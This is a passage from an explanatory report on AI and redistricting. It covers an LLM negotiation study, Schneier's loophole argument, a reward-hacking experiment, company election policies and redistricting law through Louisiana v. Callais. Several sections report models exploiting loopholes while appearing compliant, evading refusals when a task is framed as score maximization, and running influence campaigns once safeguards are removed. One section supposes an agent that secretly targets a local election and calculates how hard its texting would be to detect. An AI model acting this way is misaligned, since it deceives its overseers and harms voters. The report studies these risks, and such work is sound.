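Florida's mapmakers have disclosed much less. In April 2026 Governor Ron DeSantis gave legislators a map meant to win Republicans four more seats, and they adopted it two days later without knowing who had drawn it. A senior DeSantis official refused to explain the process when lawmakers from both parties asked. Experts told Wang that AI probably already plays a part in drawing maps, but there is no public evidence that it did in Florida.

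### Agentmandering

The most direct published test of language models in redistricting aimed at fairer maps. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agentmandering*, had one agent play the Republicans and another the Democrats in a procedure called *choose-and-freeze*, which other researchers had designed for human negotiators:

1. ReCom produces 100 possible plans for the territory that has no final districts yet.
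2. One party's agent chooses the plan it prefers.
3. The other party's agent freezes one district from that plan, which becomes final.
4. The agents swap roles and repeat the process on the remaining territory.

The agents were instructed to maximize their party's advantage within the law and given descriptions of packing and cracking, but they could only choose from the plans ReCom had produced, not draw their own.

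Li and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro and ran the procedure in every state with more than one House district. A full run took about 15 seconds for Alabama's seven districts and two minutes for California's 52. They published detailed results for seven swing states. Their main measure, "unfairness", is the share of residents whose preferred party loses in their district, estimated from the 2020 presidential vote. The table gives it for four of those states.

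| State | Agentmandering | Ordinary ReCom plans | Map in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona | 40.3% | 42.7% | 42.4% |
| Nevada | 43.0% | 43.9% | 42.9% |
| Pennsylvania | 34.8% | 36.6% | 36.1% |
| Wisconsin | 39.3% | 42.1% | 39.6% |

The procedure beat ordinary ReCom plans in all seven states and the current map in all but Nevada. Its results varied far less between runs. Eight other language models produced nearly the same scores. When Li and colleagues replaced the agents with simple rules, such as always picking the plan that most favours one's own party, the results were just as stable but scored worse on unfairness. They conclude that the stability comes mainly from the procedure.

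However, an unfair map can have a low unfairness score. In the 25-voter state, the map that gives Party A three of the five seats with 40% of the vote scores 20%, because five voters live in districts their party loses. The map with horizontal districts scores 40%, and the map with vertical districts, which divides the seats in proportion to the vote, scores 0%. Lopsided districts, including packed ones, lower the score. The study's "partisan bias" measure is the average Democratic margin across districts, and that average barely changes when the lines move. In the 25-voter state, it would be the same for all 4,006 maps.

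The study did not measure seats won, so it does not show whether either agent served its party well. Li and colleagues also did not test an agent drawing a map for one party alone, compare the agents with a search method such as short bursts, or involve real negotiators or a court.

### Which steps agents speed up

The joint search has seven steps, and agents help much more with some than with others.

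| Step | What slows a party down | What agents change |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Returns arrive late and in different formats, and ballots are secret | Faster collection and cleaning, but no access to individual votes |
| Modelling | Writing code and estimating small effects | Faster code, but the same weak evidence about voting rules |
| Optimization | Adapting a search to one state's laws | Probably most of the programming work |
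| Legal drafting | Lawyers' time | Faster drafts, which lawyers still have to check |
| Litigation | Expert analysis and court calendars | Faster analysis for both sides, but the same calendars |
| Holding office | Winning elections and votes in the legislature | Almost nothing |
| Observing results | Waiting for elections | Almost nothing |

The evidence is strongest for coding. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, gives them tasks that people have also completed and rates each task by how long it took the people. In its original results, the length of the tasks that leading models could complete doubled every four months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported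 that some capabilities were still improving exponentially. Training has driven the gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer.

Searching for a map is this kind of task because a program can check a plan's populations, connections and past votes in moments. The search can still take skilled programming. Herschlag and colleagues, for example, had to switch algorithms to sample Ohio's maps, and an agent could probably have shortened that work. But no published study appears to have tested whether an agent finds maps that win more seats than those found by a skilled consultant or by the short-burst program, which is only a few lines long.

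Agents do worse at work that requires judgment. METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America. The models fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. Redistricting requires judgment about which past elections to trust and how irregular a district a court will tolerate. For voting rules, the difficulty is the noisy estimates described earlier, which better code would not fix.

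Nobody appears to have published a test of agents drafting election bills or running an election lawsuit from start to finish. Agents could plausibly read all 50 states' election codes and draft a bill in an afternoon, but a party that controls a state's legislature and governorship already has lawyers who can write one. Computer analysis already matters in court. When a Utah judge threw out the legislature's map in November 2025, her ruling cited a simulation in which the map was more Republican than over 99% of maps drawn without political considerations, according to Wang. Agents could help plaintiffs produce such an analysis sooner and help the state look for flaws in it.

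Agents barely affect the last two steps. A party without a majority cannot enact a map, however good it is, and it learns how the map performs only at the next election. If a party redrew its map for every House election, each round would take two years. Cutting drafting time from three weeks to one day would shorten that round by less than 3%.

Faster drafting matters more when a deadline is close. After the *Callais* decision in late April 2026, three states moved to redraw their maps with a general election just over six months away. Saving three weeks could decide whether a state can use a new map that year.

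Lower costs could also matter in places that have never paid for an expert search. A county commission or city council with a few districts could ask an agent to do the work of a congressional mapmaker's consultant. Many small maps together could have a larger effect than improvements to maps that professionals already draw. But this is a guess, since no one seems to have measured how local governments use agents to draw districts.

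### Schneier's argument about loopholes

The security researcher Bruce Schneier argues more broadly that AI will find loopholes in legal and political systems as hackers find them in software. He defines a *hack* as a trick that follows a system's rules but subverts their intent. Harvard Magazine's *Prepare for AI Hackers* (2023) describes two ways this could happen. A person could give an AI the world's tax codes and tell it to find the most profitable loopholes, or an AI working on another task could find one by accident. The accidental case worries Schneier more because nobody may notice it. In 2023 he called such AI hackers science fiction, though not "stupid science fiction".

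*When AIs Start Hacking* (Schneier, 2021) argues that an AI needs a precise goal and feedback on its progress to hack a system. Chess provides both. Most human systems are ambiguous, which protects them in the near term, but the tax code is more exposed because it is well specified and almost entirely digital. By this reasoning, district maps are more exposed than voting rules, because a computer can score a map but cannot compute the effects of a voting rule.

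The best recent evidence for Schneier's view comes from an experiment with simulated regulations. For *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026), Liu, Mou and colleagues built 72 rule systems. They based 32 on real regulations with loopholes that authorities had later closed, and removed the fixes. They planted loopholes in the other 40, half of which had realistic settings and half fictional worlds.

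A language model received the rules and the scoring system, but no instruction to look for loopholes. It wrote plans, another model simulated and scored them, and training rewarded the highest-scoring plans. Whenever a plan succeeded by exploiting a loophole, the researchers' system added a rule against it and training continued. The model rediscovered 61% of the historical loopholes. In a simulation of American drug patent law, it first found a way for drug companies to repeatedly delay generic competitors, a tactic Congress had restricted in 2003. It later found tactics that were still legal in 2026 but that bills before Congress would ban.

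Tougher penalties delayed the first discoveries of loopholes but did not prevent most of them. When the researchers extended training tenfold in five of the systems, the model kept finding loopholes, and its later plans looked more compliant but used the same underlying trick.

Several results weaken the case, though. The same model without extra training found 54% of the historical loopholes when it wrote many plans, so reinforcement learning explains only a small part of the success. The model may have read about these loopholes, which authorities had already documented publicly. In tests with invented rules, which avoid that problem, the trained model found about 52% of the planted loopholes. The untrained model did better in the fictional worlds and worse in the realistic ones. Liu and colleagues also warn that their simulator simplifies how institutions work and that they relied on another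 language model to judge the matches.

The experiment also provided a score after every attempt, while elections give slow and noisy feedback. The model's success is therefore only weak evidence that an AI could find effective combinations of voting rules, though it is stronger evidence for map drawing. Liu and colleagues' detailed examples cover subjects such as drug patents and air fares, and no published experiment appears to have used a simulated election code.

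People have found the most important electoral loopholes without AI, including redrawing districts mid-decade and drawing them to exploit unequal turnout. An AI agent might find subtler loopholes, but a party would still have to hold office to use most of them.

Schneier thinks AI could also help lawmakers by testing a bill for loopholes before it passes. Without such testing, people look for the loopholes afterward. *Hacking the Tax Code* gives the example of the 2017 cap on the property tax deduction, which some taxpayers tried to avoid by paying their 2018 bills early. The tax authority ruled within weeks that this mostly did not work, but other loopholes stay open until they become normal practice. In an essay for Harvard's Belfer Center, Schneier worries about a transition period in which AIs find hundreds of loopholes in old laws at once, more than existing institutions can handle.

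### AI companies' election rules

Anyone using a commercial model also has to follow its developer's rules. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, ban political campaigning, lobbying, election interference and "demobilization", which means discouraging people from voting. They also ban automating high-stakes legal decisions without human review.

OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* allow campaigns to use the company's models to analyse data, do research, write code and comply with the law, but not to mass-produce campaign messages, run chatbots that talk to voters, or decide which people should get which message. Using the models to rank voters by how much a message is expected to affect them would therefore break the rules. Neither policy mentions redistricting, and a mapmaker's work mostly resembles the data analysis and coding that OpenAI allows.

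Anthropic, the developer of Claude, replaced its broad ban on campaign and lobbying content with bans on deceptive or disruptive uses and on voter and campaign targeting. Under Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, contracts with certain government customers may adjust the restrictions. State governments draw most district maps, but there is no evidence that Anthropic has signed such a contract for redistricting.

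Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports tests of whether the company's models follow these rules. Given 300 harmful election requests and 300 legitimate ones, Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to all 600 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 99.8%. In longer simulated conversations about covert influence campaigns, which use fake personas or invented content, the rates were 94% and 90% respectively.

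Anthropic also tested for the first time whether a model could plan and run an influence campaign without human prompting. With safeguards in place, its latest models refused nearly every task. Without safeguards, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview completed more than half, though Anthropic says they would still need substantial human direction. Anthropic ran these tests on its own models, and the tests covered messages and deception, so they do not show whether a model would refuse to search for a partisan gerrymander, which is legal under federal law and in many states.

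Whether a model refuses also depends on how someone describes the task. Liu and colleagues found that models often refused direct requests for loopholes but almost never refused to maximize a score, even when their plans exploited the same rules. A request to maximize the seats in a spreadsheet of precincts would probably look just as harmless. When the researchers asked the trained model to review its own plans, it flagged only 37% of the loopholes.

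Company rules also need enforcement. In a test of OpenAI's earlier rules, the Mozilla Foundation got ChatGPT to write personalized campaign ads in about five minutes. OpenAI says in *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) that it now monitors for misuse and can restrict or end a user's access. It cannot do so with models that anyone can download, such as the ones Liu and colleagues trained. Ordinary map software is also free, so refusing to help with a map would do little to stop a party that already has a programmer.

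### An agent that pursues a result nobody asked for

The earlier tax example, in which a company's agent secretly tries to defeat a ballot measure, resembles Schneier's accidental case. For this to happen, the agent must have a goal that depends on the election, recognize that influencing the election could serve that goal, go beyond its assigned task, and have the money and accounts to act.

Liu and colleagues provide some evidence for the beginning of this sequence. Their model found loopholes while pursuing a score, although nobody had asked it to look for them. But its plans stayed within its assigned task, and it acted only in a simulation. Anthropic's test of autonomous influence campaigns is relevant to whether an agent can carry out a plan, but a tester chose the goal. No published experiment or confirmed case shows an agent deciding by itself to change an election result.

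An agent without public office could not pass a map or a voting rule, so it would be limited mainly to turnout work and attempts to influence officials. Suppose the tax measure would otherwise pass by 500 votes in a low-interest local election. Texts from an unfamiliar sender add about six voters per 1,000 people texted, and if 90% of those voters opposed the measure, the net gain would be 4.8 votes. The agent would have to text more than 100,000 people, which would be hard to hide from whoever pays for the texts. If the margin were only 20 votes, about 4,200 texts would be enough. Small local contests are therefore the easiest for such an agent to change, and journalists and researchers watch them least.

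## Population, compactness and state-law limits on maps

A consultant, a short-burst program and an AI agent must all produce maps that meet the same legal rules. A rule can be a hard constraint, so that the program discards every plan that breaks it, or a penalty, which lowers a plan's score but which a large enough gain elsewhere can outweigh. The rule has no effect if the plans the program would have picked already comply. In the ensemble formula from O'Sullivan and colleagues, these three cases correspond to an infinite J, a finite J and a J of zero.

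The law often lets whoever writes the program decide whether a criterion is a hard constraint or a quantity to optimize. For Wisconsin's legislative maps, Amunson and colleagues made equal population, contiguity, ward lines and the boundaries of tribal reservations hard constraints, and had the program split as few counties and municipalities as possible. They used compactness both as a constraint and as a quantity to maximize.

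Mexico has turned its rules into an explicit score. According to Levin, its electoral institute has used an algorithm since 1996 to propose a first map, and the parties can then submit maps that score better. A party with a good search program could look for a map that both beats the official score and gains the party seats. Levin notes some doubt about whether the institute always adopts the better-scoring map.

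### Equal population

Between 1842 and 1901, Congress added requirements that House districts elect one member each, then have equal populations, then be compact. It dropped the last two requirements in 1929, when growing cities threatened the Republican majority. In the 1930s New York's largest district had 799,407 people and its smallest had 90,671, so a vote in the smallest carried almost nine times as much weight. The Supreme Court ended such gaps in 1964, when it required equal population for congressional districts in *Wesberry v. Sanders* and for state legislatures in *Reynolds v. Sims*.

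The Supreme Court requires a state to justify almost any avoidable population difference between its U.S. House districts, and many states make them equal to within one person. For state legislatures, the Court normally accepts a gap between the largest and smallest districts of up to 10% of the ideal district population.

Equal population is a hard constraint that limits how many seats a gerrymanderer can win. If districts in the 25-voter state could be any size, Party A could win four of the five seats by putting one of its ten voters in each of four districts and everyone else in the fifth. With equal districts, it can win at most three.

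The 10% allowance gives some of that back. Suppose each party dominates a region with half the state's people, and the legislature has 100 seats. A mapmaker who puts 5% fewer people than the ideal in one party's districts and 5% more in the other's gives the first party 52 or 53 seats instead of 50. Tightening the limit from 1% to exact equality matters much less, because mapmakers can usually close the gap by moving a few census blocks.

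### Contiguity and county lines

Contiguity, the rule that a district must be connected, is also a hard constraint, but a weak one. Even without this rule, Party A could not win a fourth seat in the 25-voter state, because each seat takes three votes. In a real state, a mapmaker can often satisfy the rule by joining distant neighbourhoods with a thin corridor.

A contiguity violation can still invalidate a map. In December 2023, Wisconsin's Supreme Court struck down both of the state's legislative maps because some districts were not contiguous. The Republican advantage did not depend on the detached pieces, but the ruling forced the state to adopt new maps.

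County rules usually limit how many counties a map may split, but exact population equality sets a minimum number of splits. A map with eight districts almost always needs at least seven, counting a county in three pieces as two splits. With fewer, shared counties could not connect all eight districts, so some smaller group of districts would consist entirely of whole counties. Those counties' populations would have to add up to exactly the right number, which almost never happens.

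Missouri's 2025 congressional map reached this minimum. Republican legislators drew it to win the Kansas City seat of Emanuel Cleaver, a Democrat, according to Brookings' *Will Virginia be the final mid-decade redistricting battle?* (2026). Opponents sued, and the trial judge compared the new map with the one legislators passed in 2022. The Circuit Court of Jackson County's *Wise v. State of Missouri* (2026) records that the new map splits five counties a total of seven times, while the old one split nine counties ten times. Split municipalities fell from 31 to 13.

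Kansas City is one of the 13. The map puts about 126,000 of its residents in one district, 175,000 in another and 208,000 in a third. Earlier maps had also divided the city three ways, but this one moved more of its people into the two neighbouring districts. A limit on the number of splits still lets the mapmaker choose which counties to split, and a party can crack a city by splitting only the county around it.

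### Two formulas for compactness

The two measures of compactness that courts see most often compare a district with a circle. *Polsby-Popper* uses the district's area and perimeter:

Polsby-Popper = 4π × area / perimeter²

*Reock* divides the district's area by the area of the smallest circle that contains it. Both scores are 1 for a circle and approach 0 for long or ragged shapes.

A square with sides of 1 has a perimeter of 4, so its Polsby-Popper score is 4π / 16, or 0.785. A rectangle 4 long and 1 wide has a perimeter of 10, so it scores 4π × 4 / 100, or 0.503. The Reock score uses the smallest circle that encloses the shape, which for both of these shapes passes through the corners.

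| Shape | Polsby-Popper | Reock |
|---|---|---|
| Circle | 1 | 1 |
| Square | 0.785 | 0.637 |
| 4-by-1 rectangle | 0.503 | 0.300 |

A district's Polsby-Popper score depends heavily on how detailed the map of its border is. A square district 10 kilometres across, with a shoreline on one side, scores 0.785 on a coarse map that shows the shore as a straight line. A detailed map that follows every inlet might make the shore 30 kilometres long. The perimeter would then rise from 40 to 60 kilometres and the score would fall to 0.349, although the district contains the same people. The Reock score hardly changes, because the smallest circle that encloses the district is almost the same.

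Mapping programs can also give different Reock scores for the same district. At the Missouri trial, one program gave District 4 the same score as its 2012 version, and another scored it 0.02 lower.

These problems help explain why statutes seldom set a minimum compactness score. A minimum that suits districts with straight county lines would rule out districts along a winding river or coast. Neighbouring districts also share borders, so smoothing one can make another less compact. Missouri's constitution requires districts "as compact and as nearly equal in population as may be". The Supreme Court of Missouri reads "compact" to mean closely united territory, not only a regular shape, and has declined to adopt a threshold. Under its decision in *Healey v. State of Missouri* (2026), challengers must show that a district departs from compactness and that other recognized aims, such as following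 county lines, do not explain the departure.

### Why ReCom plans are compact anyway

ReCom produces fairly compact districts even when the mapmaker doesn't ask for them, because it favours districts with many spanning trees. Sixteen precincts in a four-by-four square have 100,352 spanning trees. In a two-by-eight block, which has the proportions of the 4-by-1 rectangle, they have 10,864, and in a single row they have one. If ρ is 1 and everything else is equal, a plan containing the square is about nine times as likely as one containing the two-by-eight block.

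In Missouri, a plaintiffs' expert, Dr. Stern, generated thousands of plans to test whether the 2025 map was unusually irregular. The judge gave the analysis little weight, partly because the algorithm favours compact maps over maps that do better on other principles. Most of the sampled plans also allowed districts to differ from the ideal population by up to 1%, so two districts could be more than 15,000 people apart. Stern had apparently not tried to keep towns whole either.

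### What compactness costs a gerrymanderer

In the 25-voter state, Party A loses nothing by drawing compact districts. The map that gives it three of the five seats has an average Polsby-Popper score of 0.51, compared with 0.44 for the maps with straight rows or columns. The gerrymander also scores better on Reock. But five-cell districts can take only a few shapes, so a larger example is a better test.

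In a hypothetical circular state with eight districts, a central city has 40% of the people, and a quarter of them vote for Party A. Outside the city, 70% do, which gives Party A 52% of the statewide vote. If the mapmaker keeps the city's voters together as far as possible, they fill three districts, and Party A wins the other five. If the mapmaker cuts the state into eight equal pie slices, Party A gets 52% of the vote in every district and wins all eight seats. Each slice has a Polsby-Popper compactness score of 0.64.

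A rule strict enough to forbid those slices would forbid most real maps. Missouri's 2025 map averages about 0.35, converted from the trial court's figure for another measure, Schwartzberg, which is one divided by the square root of Polsby-Popper. The comparison is rough because real borders are more ragged than the slices of an imaginary state. The imaginary state's score falls to 0.43 with 16 slices and 0.26 with 32, so a minimum of 0.3 would restrict a party that needed 32 districts to reach into one city. The party's greater risk with the eight-slice map is its thin margin, since a swing of just over two points would lose it every seat.

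Missouri's map is a real case in which a party sought a seat and improved its compactness scores at the same time. The trial court compared the last three congressional maps on several measures:

| Map | Convex hull (higher is more compact) | Schwartzberg (lower is more compact) | Ratings based on people's judgments (higher is more compact) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 0.752 | 1.98 | 48.8 |
| 2022 | 0.786 | 1.84 | 57.2 |
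| 2025 | 0.802 | 1.71 | 63 |

The ratings come from a model of how judges, officials and ordinary citizens react to district shapes. The convex hull score is a district's area divided by the area inside a rubber band stretched around it. The 2025 map had the best convex hull score of any Missouri congressional map since at least 1972. Sean Trende, who later recounted the 2026 election under the old maps, calculated the convex hull scores as an expert for the state, but experts on both sides agreed that the new map was more compact statewide than the 2022 map by the Polsby-Popper measure.

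The new map scored better than older ones, but it may not have been as compact as possible. Dr. Cervas, an expert for the plaintiffs, drew alternatives and concluded that legislators could have met their apparent goals with more compact versions of two of the disputed districts. The judge replied that the court's role was not to find "better" maps. In practice, the compactness rule sets a loose minimum based on maps that courts have already accepted. A search program could meet it by requiring each plan to score at least as well as the 2012 map, which the state's Supreme Court had upheld.

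Ohio's 2025 map gives a sense of how much room such rules leave mapmakers. Using votes from the 2018 governor's race, the map gave Democrats four fewer seats than a typical sampled plan that met the same county rules and was about as compact.

### *Rucho* and the state bans

Rules about district shape still allow so much partisan advantage that opponents of gerrymandering have asked courts to limit it directly. In *Rucho v. Common Cause* (2019), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that federal courts cannot decide such claims. The cases concerned the North Carolina map that Thomas Hofeller drew and a Democratic map in Maryland. The majority accepted that partisan gerrymandering can "reasonably seem unjust" but found no manageable standard for deciding how much advantage is too much. It pointed to state law as a remedy, citing Florida's constitutional ban on partisan maps.

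Many plaintiffs have since turned to state law and state courts. The Brennan Center for Justice's *Redistricting Litigation Roundup* (2021, updated December 2025) counted 100 lawsuits over maps adopted after the 2020 census, 45 of which claimed partisan gerrymandering under state law. Plaintiffs filed about half of the 100 cases in state courts, whereas in the previous decade they filed the great majority in federal courts.

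The effect of a state ban on partisan gerrymandering depends on the judges who apply it. Alaska's Supreme Court held in 2023 that the practice violates the state's constitution, and it rejected a plan that split the Anchorage area between two Senate districts. North Carolina's Supreme Court had also ruled against gerrymanders, and its rulings led to fairer maps for the 2022 elections. After elections made the court more conservative, it reversed those rulings, and legislators drew new gerrymanders in late 2023. Missouri's plaintiffs did not claim that the map they challenged was a partisan gerrymander.

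Unlike a rule about district shape, a ban on partisan intent restricts what a search program may optimize for without ruling out any particular map. Someone who scored plans only on compactness and county lines could lawfully arrive at a map that favors a party, but someone who reached the same map by counting that party's seats would be breaking the law.

Giving redistricting to a commission changes who decides what the mapping software optimizes for. Of the Brennan Center's 100 cases, 82 challenged maps drawn under one party's control, and three, all in Michigan, challenged an independent commission's maps. Independent commissions draw far fewer maps, so these counts are weak evidence of how much fairer their maps are.

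States can also limit how often districts are redrawn. Missouri's constitution requires legislators to draw districts after each census, but the state's Supreme Court ruled that they may do so again mid-decade. Without such a limit, a party can repeat its search for a favorable map whenever new election results arrive. Ohio redrew its congressional map seven times between 1878 and 1892 and used a different map in each of five consecutive House elections, according to Brookings.

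### California, Virginia and Florida

An independent commission normally draws California's congressional map. In November 2025, 64.4% of voters approved Proposition 50, which replaced the commission's map for three election cycles with one that favoured Democrats. Under *Rucho*, opponents could not sue in federal court over party advantage, so the California Republican Party sued, arguing instead that legislators had unlawfully used race to favour Latino voters. The Justice Department joined the suit.

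A three-judge federal panel upheld the map 2–1 in January 2026, according to The Fulcrum's *Gerrymandering Test the Boundaries of Fair Representation in 2026* (2026). The next month, the US Supreme Court allowed the state to use it. The commission had limited what Democrats could do with the map until a simple majority of voters removed that limit.

Virginia's voters approved a similar change by 52% to 48% in April 2026, as Michigan Public (2026) reported. It could have given Democrats up to four more seats. The state's constitution requires legislators to approve an amendment twice, with an election for the House of Delegates in between. They first approved this one on October 31, 2025, after early voting had begun and four days before Election Day.

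According to Ballotpedia, the plaintiffs argued that the election included the whole voting period, so the first vote had come too late. The state's Supreme Court let the referendum go ahead in April and then voided its result 4–3 on May 8, as JURIST's *Virginia Supreme Court strikes down voter-approved partisan redistricting amendment* reports. The majority reasoned that the constitution deliberately slows amendments to give voters a say between the two votes, according to Bloomberg Government's *Democrats' Midterm Math Takes Hit as Court Axes Virginia Map*. The ruling did not depend on the shape or partisan lean of any district, so drawing the districts differently could not have changed the outcome.

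Missouri's compact map also failed because of the state's process for adopting maps. Opponents collected signatures for a referendum, and in September 2026 the state's Supreme Court blocked the map for the November election (Associated Press, *Missouri court blocks Trump-backed US House map*, 2026). Voters then rejected it (Swasey, *Missouri voters turn down a Republican-backed congressional map*, 2026). Republicans could still try to redraw the districts in 2027 (Rosenbaum, *Missourians reject Trump-backed congressional map by defeating Proposition A*, 2026).

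Florida's constitution prohibits drawing districts with the intent to favour or disfavour a party, the kind of ban recommended in *Rucho*. Opponents sued over the map that Governor DeSantis signed in May 2026. In June the state's Supreme Court refused 6–1 to block it and said that a lower appeals court should consider the merits first, according to CBS News' *Florida Supreme Court keeps new congressional redistricted maps in place*. The state therefore used the map in the November election before the high court had ruled on its legality. Voters, not the ban, kept Republicans from winning any of the seats they had targeted.

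### Which rules cost seats

The equal-population requirement caps the number of seats any gerrymander can win. Limits on shape and county splits mostly change how the map looks, at least when the mapmaker can choose where the splits go. Rules about who may draw a map, for what purpose and by what procedure can stop a party from gaining any of the seats it hoped for, but only if a court or the voters act before the election.

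| Rule | What it does to a search | Effect on the seats a party can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Equal population | Hard constraint | Lowers the maximum, but exact equality adds little to a 1% limit |
| Contiguity | Hard constraint | Very small |
| County splits | Hard limit or penalty | Small if the party can split the counties that matter to it |
| Compactness | Loose minimum or penalty, and often nothing under ReCom | Small, but larger when many districts must reach into one city |
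| Ban on partisan intent | Forbids the party's objective | Potentially large, if judges enforce it in time |
| Independent commission | Takes the choice of objective away from the party | Potentially large, until voters or legislators set it aside |
| Procedure for adopting a map | Nothing | All the expected gain, if the map fails |

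## The Voting Rights Act after Louisiana v. Callais

Rules on population, shape and counties limit what districts may look like. Section 2 of the Voting Rights Act could also require a state to draw a particular kind of district. Until April 2026, it sometimes made a party keep a district that minority voters could win, even if the party would have gained a seat by splitting those voters up.

### Section 2 as a minimum

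In 1980 the Supreme Court read Section 2 as a ban on intentional discrimination only. Congress responded in 1982 by extending the ban to any practice that results in a racial group having "less opportunity than other members of the electorate" to elect representatives of its choice. It added that no group has a right to seats in proportion to its population. Both the majority and the dissent in *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026) recount this history.

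*Thornburg v. Gingles* (1986) turned the amended law into a test. Plaintiffs who objected to a map first had to show three things:

1. The minority group is large and compact enough to be a majority in a reasonably shaped district.
2. Its members mostly vote for the same candidates.
3. The white majority votes as a bloc and usually defeats those candidates.

A court then looked at the "totality of circumstances", including the state's history of discrimination in voting, racial appeals in campaigns, and how often minority candidates had won.

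Voting in Louisiana illustrates how the second and third conditions worked. In some statewide contests, as few as 12% of white voters supported the candidate Black voters preferred. If every Black voter supports that candidate and Black and white turnout is equal, the candidate gets 40 + 0.12 × 60 = 47.2% of the vote in a district that is 40% Black, and loses. The candidate wins once the district is a little over 43% Black. A *minority-opportunity district* is one where minority voters' preferred party usually wins and minority voters make up most of its winning coalition. The minority population of such a district can therefore be 50% or less.

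In effect, Section 2 set a minimum number of majority-minority districts. A map-drawing program could discard any plan that fell below it, as it would discard a plan with unequal populations. Plaintiffs could use searches like Cannon and colleagues' in Louisiana to find the extra majority-minority district that the first Gingles condition required.

Only one of the seven congressional districts Alabama drew in 2021 had a Black majority, although more than a quarter of the state's people are Black. The state argued that plaintiffs should have to compare its map with a race-blind benchmark, the typical number of majority-minority districts in millions of maps drawn by computer without considering race. In *Allen v. Milligan* (2023), the Supreme Court rejected that argument, upheld a lower court's finding that the map probably violated Section 2, and reaffirmed that the law concerned a map's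 effects, not its authors' intent.

### The ban on racial gerrymanders

The Constitution also limited how mapmakers could use race. In *Shaw v. Reno* (1993), white voters in North Carolina objected that the legislature had sorted people by race to create two majority-Black districts. The Supreme Court let them sue under the Fourteenth Amendment, even though they did not argue that the map weakened their votes. Under later rulings, if race was the predominant reason for a district's lines, the state had to show that it had a compelling interest in using race and used it no more than necessary. For about 30 years the Court assumed, without deciding, that complying with the Voting Rights Act was a compelling interest.

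A state could therefore be sued for considering race too little and then for considering it too much, as Louisiana was. About a third of its people are Black, but its 2022 map had one majority-Black district out of six. After a federal judge ruled that the map probably violated Section 2, legislators drew a second majority-Black district, which ran about 250 miles from Shreveport to Baton Rouge. They chose it over the plaintiffs' more compact proposal because it protected three Republican incumbents, including House Speaker Mike Johnson. Another group of voters then sued, and a court struck down the new district as a racial gerrymander.

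Such cases are hard to judge where race and party overlap. Suppose legislators want to make a district more Republican and move out precincts that are 80% Black and vote 90% Democratic. They may have chosen those precincts for how they vote, which federal law allows, or for their residents' race, which it does not. If moving out equally Democratic white precincts nearby would have worked just as well, the choice looks more like one based on race.

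In *Alexander v. South Carolina State Conference of the NAACP* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court put the burden on challengers to show that race, rather than politics, predominated in how a district was drawn. The Court voted 6–3 to reverse a finding that race had predominated in one of South Carolina's congressional districts, according to SCOTUSblog's *Alexander v. South Carolina State Conference of the NAACP*. If either politics or race could explain the lines, the challengers lose. The majority also said the lower court should have counted it against the challengers that they offered no alternative map with the same political result and better racial balance. Justice Kagan, dissenting, called this "effectively a requirement" to produce such a map.

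### The majority's reasoning in *Callais*

In *Callais*, decided 6–3 on April 29, 2026, the Court struck down Louisiana's second majority-Black district. Justice Samuel Alito's majority opinion held that complying with Section 2 can justify using race, but that Section 2, correctly read, had never required Louisiana to draw the district.

Alito began with Section 2's phrase "less opportunity than other members of the electorate". A voter's chance of electing a preferred candidate depends on who else is in the district, which depends on the criteria the state used to draw it. The opinion treats those criteria as parameters in a mapmaker's algorithm. Some are compulsory, such as the number of districts and the population limit. A legislature may add others, such as compactness, protecting incumbents or helping a party. Alito concluded that Section 2 entitles minority voters only to whatever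 opportunity results from the state's permissible criteria.

Alito also gave a constitutional reason. The Fifteenth Amendment forbids only intentional racial discrimination, and in his view Congress may enforce that ban but not enlarge it. Section 2 can therefore apply only where the evidence supports a "strong inference" of intentional discrimination. For example, if a state's own algorithm produced many maps with majority-minority districts, and the state rejected them all and could not give a legitimate reason, a court could infer a racial motive.

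Alito cited four changes since 1986 to justify updating the *Gingles* test. Racial gaps in registration and turnout had largely closed. Both parties had become competitive in the states where most Section 2 suits arise, and race now often correlated with party preference. The Court had held in *Rucho* that federal courts cannot hear claims of partisan gerrymandering, which gave litigants a reason to present such claims as racial ones. Computers had also made it easy to generate alternative maps.

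| Part of the test | Before *Callais* | After *Callais* |
|---|---|---|
| Large, compact minority group | A map with one more reasonably shaped majority-minority district | The map must also meet all the state's lawful aims, including political ones, as well as the state's own map does, and its author may not use race as a criterion |
| Polarized voting | Minority and white voters prefer different candidates | They must do so for reasons that party affiliation does not explain |
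| Totality of circumstances | Includes past discrimination and its lasting effects | Focuses on present-day intentional discrimination in voting |

The plaintiffs who had won the first Louisiana case failed all three parts. Their map, for instance, put Julia Letlow, a Republican incumbent, in a district with more than twice as many registered Democrats as Republicans, so it did not protect her as the state wanted.

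Justice Clarence Thomas, joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch, would have gone further and held that Section 2 does not apply to district maps.

### Kagan's dissent

Kagan, joined by Justices Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson, argued that the majority had restored the intent test Congress rejected in 1982. In her main example, a state has six districts. One is a circular county in the middle that is 90% Black, and the other five are 90% white. Legislators then cut the circle into six slices and attach each to a mostly white district.

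Suppose 90% of Black voters support Democrats and 90% of white voters support Republicans. The old map has one district that is 82% Democratic. If the slices are equal, every district on the new map is about 23% Black and 29% Democratic, and Republicans win all six. Under *Gingles*, the old district showed that a compact majority-Black district was possible. After *Callais*, the state can say it wanted six safe Republican seats. The plaintiffs must then draw a majority-Black district that is also safely Republican, which is impossible with these voting patterns.

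Kagan also objected to controlling for party, because racially polarized voting usually takes the form of voting for different parties. The new test would also do little for minority voters whose rivals belong to the same party. In a Democratic stronghold such as Harlem, a state could not claim a partisan aim, but it could say it was protecting an incumbent or keeping an existing district intact. Louisiana's older majority-Black district, which dates from a 1983 lawsuit, would be equally vulnerable.

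The majority replied that plaintiffs need to show only a strong inference of discrimination, not intent itself. It also said it was not overruling *Milligan*, because Alabama had not defended its map as partisan in 2023. Kagan pointed out that the old test already adjusted to social change, because plaintiffs could not meet its conditions once segregation or polarized voting had faded. Successful suits had become rarer in every decade since 1982.

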